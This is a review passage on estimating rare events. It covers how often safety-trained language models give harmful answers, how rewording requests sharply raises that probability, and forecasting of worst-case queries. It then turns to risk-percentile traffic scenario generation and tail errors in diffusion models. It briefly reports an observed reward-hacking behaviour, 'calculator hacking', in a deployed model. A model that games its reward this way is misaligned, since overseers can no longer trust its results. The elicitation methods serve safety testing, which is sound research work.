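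Rare harmful outputs matter because language models are used on a large scale. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites over 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a behaviour with a one-in-a-million chance per message would occur about 2,500 times a day, but a test of 10,000 messages would have a 99% chance of missing it.

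Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five on both measures, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. An automated judge labelled the answers, and with 10,000 answers per request, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would raise at least one false alarm for 63% of requests.

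A harmful output depends on two random draws, a prompt x from some distribution D and an answer y from the model π:

P = Σ_x D(x) · (probability that π gives a harmful answer to x).

A tester can tilt the prompt distribution D to make troublesome prompts more common, or tilt the model's answer distribution π to make harmful answers to a fixed prompt more common. Tilting D helps when a few unusual prompts almost always cause failure, while tilting π helps when ordinary prompts very occasionally cause failure.

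### Tilting the prompts

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, asked how often a random prompt leads a model to output a particular token t. The model always output its most probable next token, so its answer to each prompt was deterministic. They tested small transformers (the standard architecture for language models) with one, two or four layers on eight prompt distributions, including hexadecimal strings, fragments of Python code and English words. Each distribution draws the token at every position independently.

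Running 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random prompts for each model and distribution gave estimates of the true probabilities. Up to 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000 were then selected as targets. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so plain sampling would usually produce no examples of a given target. The estimates of the true probabilities are rough at the bottom of the range, where a token appears only about four times in 4.3 billion prompts.

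Two of the methods use importance sampling. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) tilts each position i separately:

q_i(token) ∝ p_i(token)·exp(β·s_i(token)).

Here p_i is the original distribution at that position, and the score s_i estimates how much the token would raise the logit of t. A logit is the number the model computes for each possible output before choosing the highest. ITGIS estimates the scores from a gradient averaged over prompts from the tilted distribution. That distribution depends on the scores, so the method refines both over 256 batches. Since the positions stay independent, the importance weight is a product of one factor per position. But ITGIS can't represent interactions between tokens, such as a target that appears only when the last two tokens of the prompt match.

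Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) tilts the whole prompt, with the logit of t as the score:

q(x) ∝ p(x)·exp(β·logit of t given x).

It samples from this distribution with a random walk through prompts. Each step picks a position at random and proposes a new token there, favouring tokens likely to raise the logit, judging by its gradient. The walk accepts or rejects the change according to the ratio of the two prompts' tilted probabilities, corrected for any bias in the proposal. The normalising constant Z cancels in this ratio, but the importance weights still require it. Wu and Hilton estimate it from the same walk, as one divided by the average of exp(−β·logit). This amounts to self-normalised weighting, which did very badly in the earlier example with a normal distribution. But they report that most of the error in their tests came from other steps.

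The other two methods use what Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation, which doesn't require finding a prompt that produces t. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) runs random prompts and records the model's final activations, the 512 numbers from which it computes the logits. QLD splits each set of activations into a component along one direction that matters for t and a remainder, then combines every component with every remainder. This turns 65,000 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these for which the model would output t. The method assumes that the component and the remainder are independent, but only ensures that they are uncorrelated. Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), a simple baseline, fits a normal distribution to the gap between the logit of t and the highest logit.

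Wu and Hilton measured the error of an estimate E of a true probability P with the loss P/E − ln(P/E) − 1. A perfect estimate has a loss of 0, a tenfold overestimate has a loss of 1.4, and a tenfold underestimate has a loss of 6.7. The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
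| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The importance samplers did best, with MHIS ahead on the larger models. Wu and Hilton think this is because interactions between tokens matter more in those models. But even a loss of 1.5 is equivalent to always overestimating the probability 11-fold, or always underestimating it almost fourfold. The scores also include a correction for the many raw estimates that were zero. The researchers fitted it using the true probabilities, which a tester with a new model wouldn't have.

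Wu and Hilton are still interested in activation extrapolation, because an importance sampler fails if it can't find a prompt that produces the rare output. They give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. No practical search could find a prompt that gives a particular hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate if we treat the output as random.

### Later work on prompts

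Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared methods on the same benchmark without the correction. Both importance samplers often gave zero for the rarest targets, while QLD overestimated the probabilities, most of all for the rarest targets. Their own method moves a population of activations through a series of rising thresholds, like the multilevel splitting used in the rocket and racing-car tests. Its squared error on a logarithmic scale was lower than QLD's for all three models. QLD did better on Wu and Hilton's loss, because that loss penalises underestimates so heavily that QLD's upward bias is an advantage. Parulekar and Liu's method samples from a simple distribution fitted to the activations, and they trace some of its worst underestimates to a poor fit in the tail.

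*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method that uses no samples. It is substantially more efficient than plain sampling for simple, wide networks whose weights are random rather than trained.

Testers can also estimate tail probabilities for commercial models whose internals they can't access. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model to define a distribution of prompts, then searches it in stages for increasingly severe behaviour. With as few as 200 evaluations, the paper estimates the probability of severe resource consumption in 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The shared prompt distribution makes the models comparable, but the probabilities may be very different for real users' prompts.

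### Reward training as a tilt

Many developers train a language model to earn a high reward r(y), often learned from human preferences, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀. For a given prompt, the training maximises

(mean of r under π) − (1/β)·KL(π‖π₀).

Multiplying this by β gives the quantity from the first section that only the tilted distribution maximises. Reward training with a KL penalty therefore aims at an exponential tilt of the starting model,

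π*(y) = π₀(y)·exp(βr(y)) / Z.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives this result, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves it with β defined as the inverse of the β used here.

Exponential tilting explains why safety training can make harmful answers very rare without eliminating them. Suppose the starting model gives a harmful answer 1% of the time, and βr is 10 lower for that answer than for the others. The tilt divides the odds of the harmful answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so its probability falls to about one in 2.2 million. Real training only approximates the tilted distribution π*, so the actual probability could be higher or lower.

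### Sampling a tilt without retraining the model

A negative β favours low-reward answers instead. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) uses this tilt to find bad answers and then trains the model to make them less likely. It samples the bad answers with twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) developed for language models in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*.

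The method is closely related to Feynman–Kac steering, with tokens in place of denoising steps. Its target is π₀(y)·φ(y)/Z, where φ can be exp(βr) or simply 1 for harmful answers and 0 for the rest. A "twist" function ψ estimates the average value of φ over all the ways the model might complete a partial answer. The sampler keeps K partial answers. At each step it adds a token to every one, drawn from π₀ or from another proposal distribution q, and then resamples them as before, with weights

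(π₀/q)·(new ψ/previous ψ),

where π₀/q is the ratio of the new token's probabilities.

At the last token, φ replaces the new twist function ψ. Zhao and colleagues train the twist functions but leave the language model unchanged. As in Feynman–Kac steering, the product of the average weights estimates Z, and this estimate is unbiased even when the twists are poor. If φ is 1 for harmful answers and 0 otherwise, Z is the probability of a harmful answer.

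An estimate can be right on average but wrong in most runs. Suppose one answer in 1,000 has an opening that leads to profanity 10% of the time, while all other openings lead to it once in a million. The overall probability is about one in 10,000, and 99% of profane answers have the rare opening. If the openings of 100 partial answers are sampled from π₀, then 90% of runs will contain no rare opening, even with perfect twists. The estimate is about 100 times too low in those runs and at least ten times too high in the others. Zhao and colleagues therefore also use the twists to choose tokens, multiplying each token's probability by its twist. With perfect twists, 99% of the partial answers would then have the rare opening, and every run would give the correct estimate.

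Liu, Didier and colleagues avoid learning twists by using the language model's internal activations to group similar partial answers. Each partial answer carries a share of the total probability. At intervals, the method gives every group about the same number of copies and divides the group's probability equally among them. A group with 0.1% of the probability gets about as much computation as one with 90%. The estimate is right on average for any grouping, and the same samples can be reused with a different definition of harm. But the original model generates every new token, so important tokens that it almost never chooses remain hard to find.

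In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) tilt whole answers with a Markov chain. Each step cuts an existing answer at a random point and generates a new ending. If the model itself writes the ending, the base probabilities cancel, and the chain accepts the change with probability min(1, exp(β·(new score − old score))).

They applied this method to a small model trained on children's stories, with reading difficulty as the score. They ran chains at ten tilt strengths in each direction and combined all the samples to estimate the original distribution. Using about 400 million generated tokens, the method reached probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than direct sampling did. The most extreme estimates are probably correct only to an order of magnitude, since some changed by almost their full value when the chains ran twice as long. Many of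 the hardest-to-read stories repeated one syllable dozens of times, and the model gave this text a high probability even though no person would write it. Because the language model is itself the system under test, this is a finding about that system, whereas unrealistic output from a traffic model would be an error in the simulation.

### Harmful answers to a single request

Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of harm with ordinary importance sampling. They sample answers from an altered, less safe version of the model and reweight them to match the original model's distribution. To keep the weights stable, they can blend the two models or use the original to finish the answer, since tokens sampled from the original alone have a probability ratio of 1. They choose the settings with a form of the cross-entropy method.

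This matched estimates from 10,000 plain samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 answers were enough to estimate the probability of an event that occurs around once in 10,000 answers, which 500 plain samples would miss 95% of the time. The comparison on harmful requests includes only requests for which plain sampling found at least one harmful answer, so it can't confirm the much smaller estimates, some of which are below one in a billion.

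Angell and colleagues also had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safety training. The estimated probability of harm often changed by orders of magnitude. In one case, the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B rose from about one in eight million for the original wording to 28% for the worst rewording. When they drew plain samples for the rewordings with the highest estimates, harmful answers did appear sooner. A very low estimate for one request is therefore weak evidence about similar requests.

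In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) test whether samplers of this kind produce the right variety of rare answers. They generated 50 million responses to each of 20 prompts with a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and used text patterns to label seven behaviours, such as profanity or switching language. From these they built 21 tasks, in which the probability of the target behaviour ranges from about one in 100,000 to one in ten. A sampler's outputs must show the behaviour at least 10% of the time, and its score is the KL divergence, in both directions, between the distribution of its examples and the true distribution.

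No method was accurate while using little compute. Methods that need no training, such as writing a special prompt or altering the model's activations, stopped improving after about 100,000 model runs. Fine-tuning on real examples of the behaviour overtook them after about a million runs, but those examples had to be found by plain sampling, which a rare-event method is supposed to avoid. Learned twists did no better than this fine-tuning. However, Xun and colleagues gave every method only yes-or-no labels, and twists may be easier to learn from a graded score.

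In one example, the best prompt had a divergence of about 25 in each direction, compared with 3.1 and 4.3 for fine-tuning. A divergence of 25 means that a typical true example is about e²⁵ (70 billion) times less likely among the sampler's examples than it should be. Importance weights can't correct such a mismatch with any practical number of samples. Altering the activations, as Angell and colleagues do, did even worse in this example. Its failures depended more on which behaviour was tested than on how rare that behaviour was, so success with harmful requests may not carry over to other behaviours.

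### Forecasting the worst query

A developer may also want to know how bad the worst of a million queries will be after testing only a thousand. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from each query's elicitation probability p, the chance that an answer to it shows the behaviour. They convert it to a score

ψ = −log(−log p),

and assume that, for high scores, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ is a straight line, aψ + b. The slope a is negative. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. Setting the share to 1/n gives the score that one query in n exceeds,

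ψ_n = −(log n + b)/a.

(The paper prints this with the wrong sign on b.) If Q(n) is the corresponding elicitation probability, then

−log Q(n) = exp(b/a)·n^(1/a).

If Q is the highest elicitation probability among n queries, −log Q falls by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. For example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has one above one in 10,000. Then −log₁₀ Q falls from 6 to 4, a reduction of one third. Repeating that reduction for each further tenfold increase in n gives a forecast of 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 queries, 1.7% for the worst of 100,000, and 6.5% for the worst of a million.

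The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which shows that the maximum of many independent draws tends towards one of three families of distributions under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, which has an exponential tail. They expect it here by analogy with the scaling laws of model training, so the case for it is mainly empirical. The formula also implies that Q(n) approaches 1 as n grows, so it can't describe a model with a safeguard that keeps every query's probability below, say, 1%.

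The main experiments used 100,000 model-written queries about each of 19 dangerous substances. Jones and colleagues usually measured the probability of one fixed sentence, or of a keyword within it, because this takes a single model run. They based each forecast on 100 to 1,000 queries and compared it with results for at least 10,000. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was off by a factor of ten.

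| Quantity forecast | Line through the top ten | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one occurrence | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50. Forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three powers of ten on average. Forecasts from the line were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the normal distribution.

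In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues repeatedly sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any that contained the keyword. The forecasts were off by an average of only 0.17 powers of ten, but these probabilities were larger, which leaves less room for error on this scale. In three quarters of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

The deployments in these tests were at most about 1,000 times larger than the evaluations and drew queries from the same distribution. 1,000 test queries would have to be extrapolated a millionfold to cover a billion real ones, and users may change their behaviour in the meantime. Angell and colleagues also used their importance-sampling estimates to forecast the worst case for unseen queries. But their "deployment" set was little more than twice the size of the evaluation set, and the random split could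 put rewordings of the same request in both.

### Forecasts from real conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) use real prompts without tilting in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took the beginnings of ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased OpenAI model write the next response, and had another model grade it. After release, they compared the predicted rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour with the rates in actual use. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

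Most predictions were within a factor of two to five. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was 21-fold, for a form of reward hacking called "calculator hacking". The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the observed rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools behaved, rather than from changes in what users asked. Overall, the predictions for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, but they were better for behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

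OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, include standard tests on real prompts chosen because they had caused earlier models to misbehave. Where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the results of these tests predicted the direction of change only 54% of the time, compared with 92% for the replayed conversations. Selecting difficult prompts resembles a tilt of unknown strength without importance weights, so it can expose failures but can't show how common they are.

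Replaying conversations without a tilt also has a detection limit. Williams and colleagues estimate that they could detect a new kind of misbehaviour only at rates of about 0.003% or higher, and that rate would still mean 75,000 cases a day across 2.5 billion messages. Tilting the answers to each real prompt could detect misbehaviour at lower rates, and Angell and colleagues suggest applying their method to a realistic distribution of ordinary prompts. At 500 answers per prompt, 1.3 million conversations would require 650 million answers. Jones and colleagues suggest reducing the amount of sampling by stopping early on queries that are unlikely to be among the worst.

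## How extreme a generated highway scenario is

The effect of a given tilt strength depends on how much the score varies within a scene. If the scores in a scene are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a tilt of strength β raises their mean by βσ², or βσ standard deviations. At β = 2, the new mean is at the 66th percentile of the original scores if σ = 0.2, but at the 98th if σ = 1. Applying the same β to a thousand scenes therefore gives a mixture of mild and extreme cases.

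In *How corner is a corner case?*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let the tester request a percentile of risk instead. Their generator takes about one second of recorded highway traffic and produces the next seven seconds. A request for the 90th percentile should give a future more dangerous than 90% of the ways the traffic could naturally have continued. The generator meets these requests very accurately, as judged by the researchers' own estimate of what is natural. But the highest percentile they requested was the 90th, and tilts are mostly used to study far rarer events.

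### Post-encroachment time

The measure of risk is post-encroachment time (PET), which *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) defines as the time when the second vehicle enters a piece of road minus the time when the first vehicle leaves it. A PET of zero means both vehicles were in the same place at once.

*hia-gat* (2026), a study of freeway traffic, measures PET only during lane changes. Liu and colleagues measure it wherever the tested car and another vehicle drive over the same piece of road, which includes ordinary following. For example, a car travelling at 25 metres per second, 25 metres behind the vehicle in front, has a PET of 1 second. Liu and colleagues take the smallest PET between the tested car and any surrounding vehicle, and cap it at 4 seconds.

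Under this definition, short gaps are common. *Generalized Coordination of Partially Cooperative Urban Traffic* (2025) classifies an encounter as critical if its PET is below 1 second. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, a simple planner driving among recorded highway vehicles had a PET that short in 45% of cases.

A PET of 1 second is more unusual in sparse traffic than in dense traffic. With two to four other vehicles around the tested car, 31.9% of natural futures have a PET of 1 second or less, which puts 1 second at about the 68th percentile of risk. With at least eight others, the share is 60.9%, and 1 second is at the 39th percentile. A 1-second threshold would therefore select fairly risky futures in sparse traffic and fairly calm ones in dense traffic.

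### Learning what is natural

To translate a percentile into a gap, the method needs F_H(y), the probability that traffic with history H continues with a PET of at most y. The recordings contain only one future for each history, so a neural network has to learn from many different histories at once. It outputs a probability for a PET of exactly zero, one for the 4-second cap, and one for each of 64 equal intervals in between. Training minimises the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which for an observed gap z is

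CRPS = ∫ [F_H(y) − 1(z ≤ y)]² dy,

where 1(z ≤ y) is 1 if z ≤ y and 0 otherwise. A lower value means a better prediction. The researchers then used 504 separate clips to bring the predicted probabilities closer to observed frequencies.

The clips come from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. *The highD Dataset* (Krajewski, Bock and colleagues, 2018) describes 16.5 hours of video, covering 110,000 vehicles and 45,000 km of driving. Vehicles are visible for a median of only 14 seconds, according to *Highway traffic data* (2019). Liu and colleagues kept a clip only if every vehicle stayed in view for the full seven-second future, which left 9,913 of 53,248 candidate histories for training. Fast vehicles leave the picture sooner, so the remaining clips probably under-represent fast traffic.

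The researchers tested this reference distribution separately from the generator, on 11,649 clips from other recordings. Its average CRPS was 0.106 seconds, compared with 0.338 for the best standard method and 0.604 for a distribution that ignores the history. They also checked calibration, meaning whether 5% of observed gaps fall below the predicted 5% point, 10% below the 10% point, and so on. The largest error was 1.1 percentage points for the levels from 5% to 30%, which cover the dangerous side. On the calm side it was 7.9 points, which exceeds the five-point tolerance they used to judge the generator.

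### From a percentile to a traffic scene

For a requested risk percentile p, the target gap is

q_H(p) = the smallest y for which F_H(y) ≥ 1 − p.

At p = 0.9, this is the gap that marks off the most dangerous tenth of natural futures.

A diffusion model then generates all the vehicles' paths together, starting from their recorded positions and speeds. Its inputs include the percentile, the target gap and a summary of F_H. Guidance acts during the last 15 of 50 denoising steps. It measures the PET of the current estimate, makes a tiny trial change to the paths and measures the PET again. It uses the difference to calculate a move that should bring the PET 80% of the way to the target. It can repeat this up to six times per denoising step, shifting positions by at most half a metre each time. Further corrections keep vehicles on the road and prevent the surrounding vehicles from overlapping.

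Ties complicate the scoring. Suppose 30% of natural futures reach the 4-second cap. All requests from p = 0 to p = 0.3 then have the same target, and a future with a 4-second gap has no single percentile. Liu and colleagues give each outcome y the interval

[1 − F_H(y), 1 − (probability of a gap strictly below y)],

which in this case runs from 0 to 0.3. The error is the distance from p to the interval, or zero if p lies inside it. The same rule applies to a PET of zero. If the reference distribution gives collisions a probability of 0.1%, any collision satisfies every request from the 99.9th percentile upwards, whether it is a light scrape or a high-speed crash.

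### The 1,440 requests

The main test used 96 histories, five percentiles (the 10th, 30th, 50th, 70th and 90th) and three random starting points for each combination. Of the 1,440 generated futures, 1,422 (98.75%) were within 0.05 of the requested percentile, including all 111 whose target was a tie. Success rates on two other sets of recordings were 95.1% and 99.2%.

The researchers then switched off the two ways in which the request influences the generator:

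| Version | Within 0.05 of request | Mean percentile error | Mean error in PET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 98.75% | 0.007 | 0.010 s |
| Guidance only | 95.07% | 0.015 | 0.017 s |
| Request as network input only | 24.79% | 0.166 | 0.116 s |
| Neither | 16.18% | 0.298 | 0.162 s |

The version with neither is little better than chance, because a random natural future would fall within 0.05 of a requested value at least 10% of the time. Guidance provides nearly all of the precision.

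This matters for the comparison with *RADE* (2025), a diffusion model whose users set a physical level of risk. Because RADE's code is not public, Liu and colleagues reproduced its conditioning and gave their version the same target gaps. It met 14.3% of the requests. However, it had no guidance towards the target, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether percentiles are better than physical risk levels. A guided model given the same gaps, expressed in seconds, would probably do about as well as the full method.

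The high success rate is also partly built into the procedure. Guidance stops once the percentile is within 0.01 of the request according to the reference distribution, and the same distribution then scores the result. The 98.75% therefore shows that the search nearly always converges, not that the percentiles are right. Liu and colleagues separate the two questions with a bound:

true percentile error ≤ measured percentile error + ε_H,

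where ε_H is the largest error in F_H at any gap. They add that the pooled tests don't reveal ε_H for an individual history.

The method also works with other measures of risk. When time to collision replaced PET, the generator met 98.6% of requests with guidance and 17.2% without it, with no retraining.

### Beyond the 95th percentile

A generated future meets a request for the 90th percentile if it falls between the 85th and 95th percentiles, and the calibration check also stops at the 95th. The paper therefore has no direct evidence that the method works for rarer futures.

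A tolerance of 0.05 would be useless at extreme percentiles. Any future above the 94.99th percentile would satisfy a request for the 99.99th, so a one-in-20 future could pass as a one-in-10,000 future. A future at the 99.99th percentile would also satisfy a request for the 96th. The average error is much smaller than the tolerance, but still too large for such requests. If guidance stopped 0.01 short of the 99.99th percentile, it would produce a future at the 98.99th, a level that natural traffic exceeds about 100 times as often as the 99.99th.

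A stricter stopping rule could fix that part of the problem, but the reference distribution would still be unreliable. Suppose the true probability of a PET below 0.2 seconds is one in 10,000 and the network estimates one in 1,000. This error adds at most 0.2 × 0.0009², or 0.00000016 seconds, to an average CRPS of about 0.1, so training would do almost nothing to correct it. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) shows that good overall calibration doesn't guarantee calibration for extremes. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues, 2025) found this weakness in three kinds of wind-speed model, and more flexible models didn't remove it. Liu and colleagues could test the 99th percentile, which about 116 of their 11,649 test clips should exceed, but only about one clip should exceed the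 99.99th, which is too few for a test.

Having only one observed future per history also makes it hard to tell whether the reference distribution is right for each kind of history, even at moderate percentiles. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of history, and a gap below half a second follows 9% of the first kind and 1% of the second. A reference distribution that predicts 5% for both would pass a pooled calibration check. But it would place a half-second gap at the 95th percentile of extremeness for both kinds, when the correct percentile is the 91st for the first and the 99th for the second.

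### Rare in this scene or rare on the road

Even a perfect conditional percentile doesn't show how rare a future is across all driving. If a car is already skidding in one history in 10,000, and half of those skids end in a crash, then a crash is unremarkable given the skid. But skids that end in a crash make up only one in 20,000 of all recorded futures. A 99th-percentile future in ordinary traffic is much more common and may be harmless.

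*Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) similarly notes that statistical unusualness and collision risk are not always equivalent. In these highway scenes, the physical differences between percentiles can be very small. Without guidance, the generated percentiles were spread over the whole scale, but the median error in PET at each requested level was only 0.03 to 0.11 seconds. Many histories evidently allow little variation in the next seven seconds, so their 90th percentile may be only slightly more dangerous than their 10th.

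Liu and colleagues suggest recording both the percentile and the PET of each test case. The target gap is known before generation, so a tester can also choose only histories in which the requested percentile corresponds to a gap below, say, 1 second. Estimating a crash rate from such gaps takes another step. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes how researchers use extreme value theory to extrapolate from near misses to collisions.

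### Same percentile, different futures

Many futures can have the same PET. The smallest gap may involve a car ahead, a car closing in from behind or a vehicle cutting in. Hitting the requested percentile doesn't show that the generator produces these cases in realistic proportions. The tested car completed no lane changes in the 1,440 futures of the main test, though it completed 25 in the 3,930 futures across all three test sets.

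The median speed of generated traffic also rose, from 25.2 metres per second at the 10th percentile to 29.8 at the 90th. Liu and colleagues regard this as an intended response to the request. They compared the generated speeds with speeds in all observed futures, but real futures of similar risk would be a better comparison. About 1,160 of the test clips should lie between the 85th and 95th percentiles, which is enough to check whether real traffic becomes risky in the same way.

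The researchers drew 15 futures per history from each of two existing generators, CTG++ and STRIVE, without specifying a percentile, and then picked the future closest to each requested percentile. If the 15 draws had been independent samples from the natural distribution, one or more would have been within 0.05 of the request at least 79% of the time. The rates were 34% for CTG++ and 25% for STRIVE. If the reference distribution is accurate, these results suggest that both generators cover too narrow a range of futures for each history.

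Variety also matters for estimating how often a planner fails. Natural futures are spread evenly over the percentiles of a correct reference distribution, so Liu and colleagues propose estimating the failure rate by combining results from a grid of requests. They note that this works only if the generated futures resemble natural ones at each level of risk.

Their test of a rule-based planner allows a rough check. The five requests are the midpoints of five equal bands, so a simple average should approximate the result in natural traffic. The share of drives with a PET below 1 second averages 44.3%, close to the 44.8% in recorded traffic. But the planner's time to collision with the vehicle behind it was under 3 seconds for an average of 0.16 seconds per drive, compared with 0.05 seconds in recorded traffic. Vehicles hit it from behind in 3.5% of generated drives and 1.0% of recorded ones,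 though the recorded figure is a single collision in 96 drives. The generated traffic may therefore put too much pressure on the planner from behind. In both generated and recorded traffic, the other vehicles replayed fixed paths and couldn't brake for the planner.

The grid is also too coarse to detect rare failures. A planner that fails only above the 99.9th percentile would pass at all five levels, so its estimated failure rate would be zero.

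### One level of risk or a spread

Conditioning on an exact risk level keeps only the futures at that level, whereas tilting keeps every level and changes only their proportions. Conditioning is useful for finding the level at which a planner begins to fail, because the tester can raise the risk in steps while keeping the history fixed. A tilted batch is more useful when the tester doesn't know which levels matter, because it contains a range of them.

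A generator that sampled each level faithfully could do both. The tester would draw a percentile u at random, favoring more dangerous ones, and request a future at that percentile. Using −log(1 − u) as the tilt's score would give β the same meaning in every scene. If there are no ties, this score has an exponential distribution with mean 1, so Z = 1/(1 − β) for β below 1, as in the first section. Tilting changes the share of futures beyond percentile 1 − δ from δ to δ^(1−β). At β = 0.5, 1% of the generated futures would lie beyond the 99.99th percentile, and each would have a known importance weight. This would require a reference distribution that is accurate at the 99.99th percentile and a generator that reproduces the natural variety of futures at each level.

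## Whether a generator produces extremes often enough

A tilt multiplies probabilities that the generator has already learned, so it passes on any error in them. It is easiest to check whether generated rainfall, fire sizes or closing speeds exceed a high threshold as often as real ones do. *Do Heavy Tails Help Diffusion?* (Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Ocello, May 2026) makes this comparison for diffusion and flow models. *Radial Tail Repair* (October 2026), by the same researchers, presents a correction for models that are already trained. On synthetic data, their standard diffusion models were reasonably accurate for events as rare as about one in 10,000, but produced too few rarer ones.

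### Why generated tails tend to be too light

Extreme values are very rare in the normally distributed noise that most diffusion and flow models start from, so the network has to stretch them a long way to produce a heavy tail. A map T is Lipschitz if there is a finite constant L such that

|T(x) − T(y)| ≤ L·|x − y|

for every pair of inputs, which means that it never magnifies a difference more than L times. Networks built from linear layers and standard activation functions have this property, as Pachebat (2026), in *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching*, points out.

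*Tails of Lipschitz Triangular Flows* (Jaini, Kobyzev and colleagues, 2019) defines a variable X as heavy-tailed if the average of exp(λX) is infinite for every λ > 0, and as light-tailed otherwise. It proves that a Lipschitz map of a light-tailed variable is also light-tailed. If the map T has Lipschitz constant L, then |T(z)| is at most |T(0)| + L|z|, so the average of exp(λ|T(Z)|) is at most exp(λ|T(0)|) times the average of exp(λL|Z|). That last average is finite for small enough λ > 0 if Z is light-tailed in both directions. The same argument works in many dimensions, with vector length in place of absolute value.

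For normal noise, Engel, Lee and Stillman (2026), in *Financial Tail Risk Beyond Lipschitz Continuity via Semi-Discrete Optimal Transport*, give an explicit bound. If X is one coordinate of the output and m is its median, then

P(|X − m| > t) ≤ 2·exp(−t²/(2L²)).

They argue that this covers diffusion models too, if L describes how the output depends on all the noise added during denoising.

A standard normal variable exceeds 4.75 about once in a million draws and 6.00 about once in a billion. Between those two points, a map with Lipschitz constant L can raise its output by at most 1.25L. In a power law with tail index 1.7, where the probability of exceeding r falls like r^(−1.7), the one-in-a-billion value is 58 times the one-in-a-million value.

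The theorem requires one L that holds for all inputs, and its conclusion concerns only the infinitely distant tail. Engel and colleagues warn that it puts little restriction on generators at the levels where people usually measure risk, because a moderate L is enough there. The hard part in practice is learning the map from noise to data where it is steepest, because examples are scarcest there. In one dimension, the slope of the increasing map equals the noise density divided by the data density. For a power law that starts at 1 and has tail index 1.7, the slope is 24 at the one-in-100 point, 115 at one in 1,000 and about 9,900 at one in a million.

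Jaini and colleagues observed the effect in Real-NVP, an invertible generative network. They trained it on data with an estimated tail coefficient of 0.81, where a larger value means a heavier tail. The network's output had a coefficient of 0.15, the same as its input noise.

### Tail coverage error

Cherkaoui and colleagues measure the problem with tail coverage error (TCE). For data with a single coordinate, the calculation is as follows:

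1. Choose a small probability p and find the threshold that a share p of the reference data exceeds.
2. Find the share r of reference values above this threshold and the share s of generated values above it.
3. Add 10⁻¹² to both shares, so that a count of zero doesn't give an infinite result, and take log(s/r).
4. Repeat for 21 values of p, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 down to the rarest level tested.

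If 1 in 1,000 real cases exceeds the threshold and 0.2 in 1,000 generated cases do, the log ratio is log 0.2 = −1.61. A negative value means the generator produces too few extremes, and a positive value means it produces too many. TCE is the absolute value of the log ratio, here 1.61.

Zero counts can distort the result. At the same threshold, a generated sample with no exceedances has a log ratio of −20.7, whether the generator can never produce one or just didn't that time. Ties in the reference data cause a similar problem. The May study reports errors between 15 and 18 for every model on KDD Cup 99, a dataset of network connections. Many of the dataset's columns take only a few values, so probably no real value in those columns exceeded the threshold while some generated values did.

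Data with many coordinates, such as hourly rainfall in 150 cities, require a choice of what to count. The coordinate version of TCE calculates a log ratio for each city and averages the absolute values. The radial version uses the length of the whole vector, which measures overall rainfall. The maximum-event version uses the rainfall in the wettest city.

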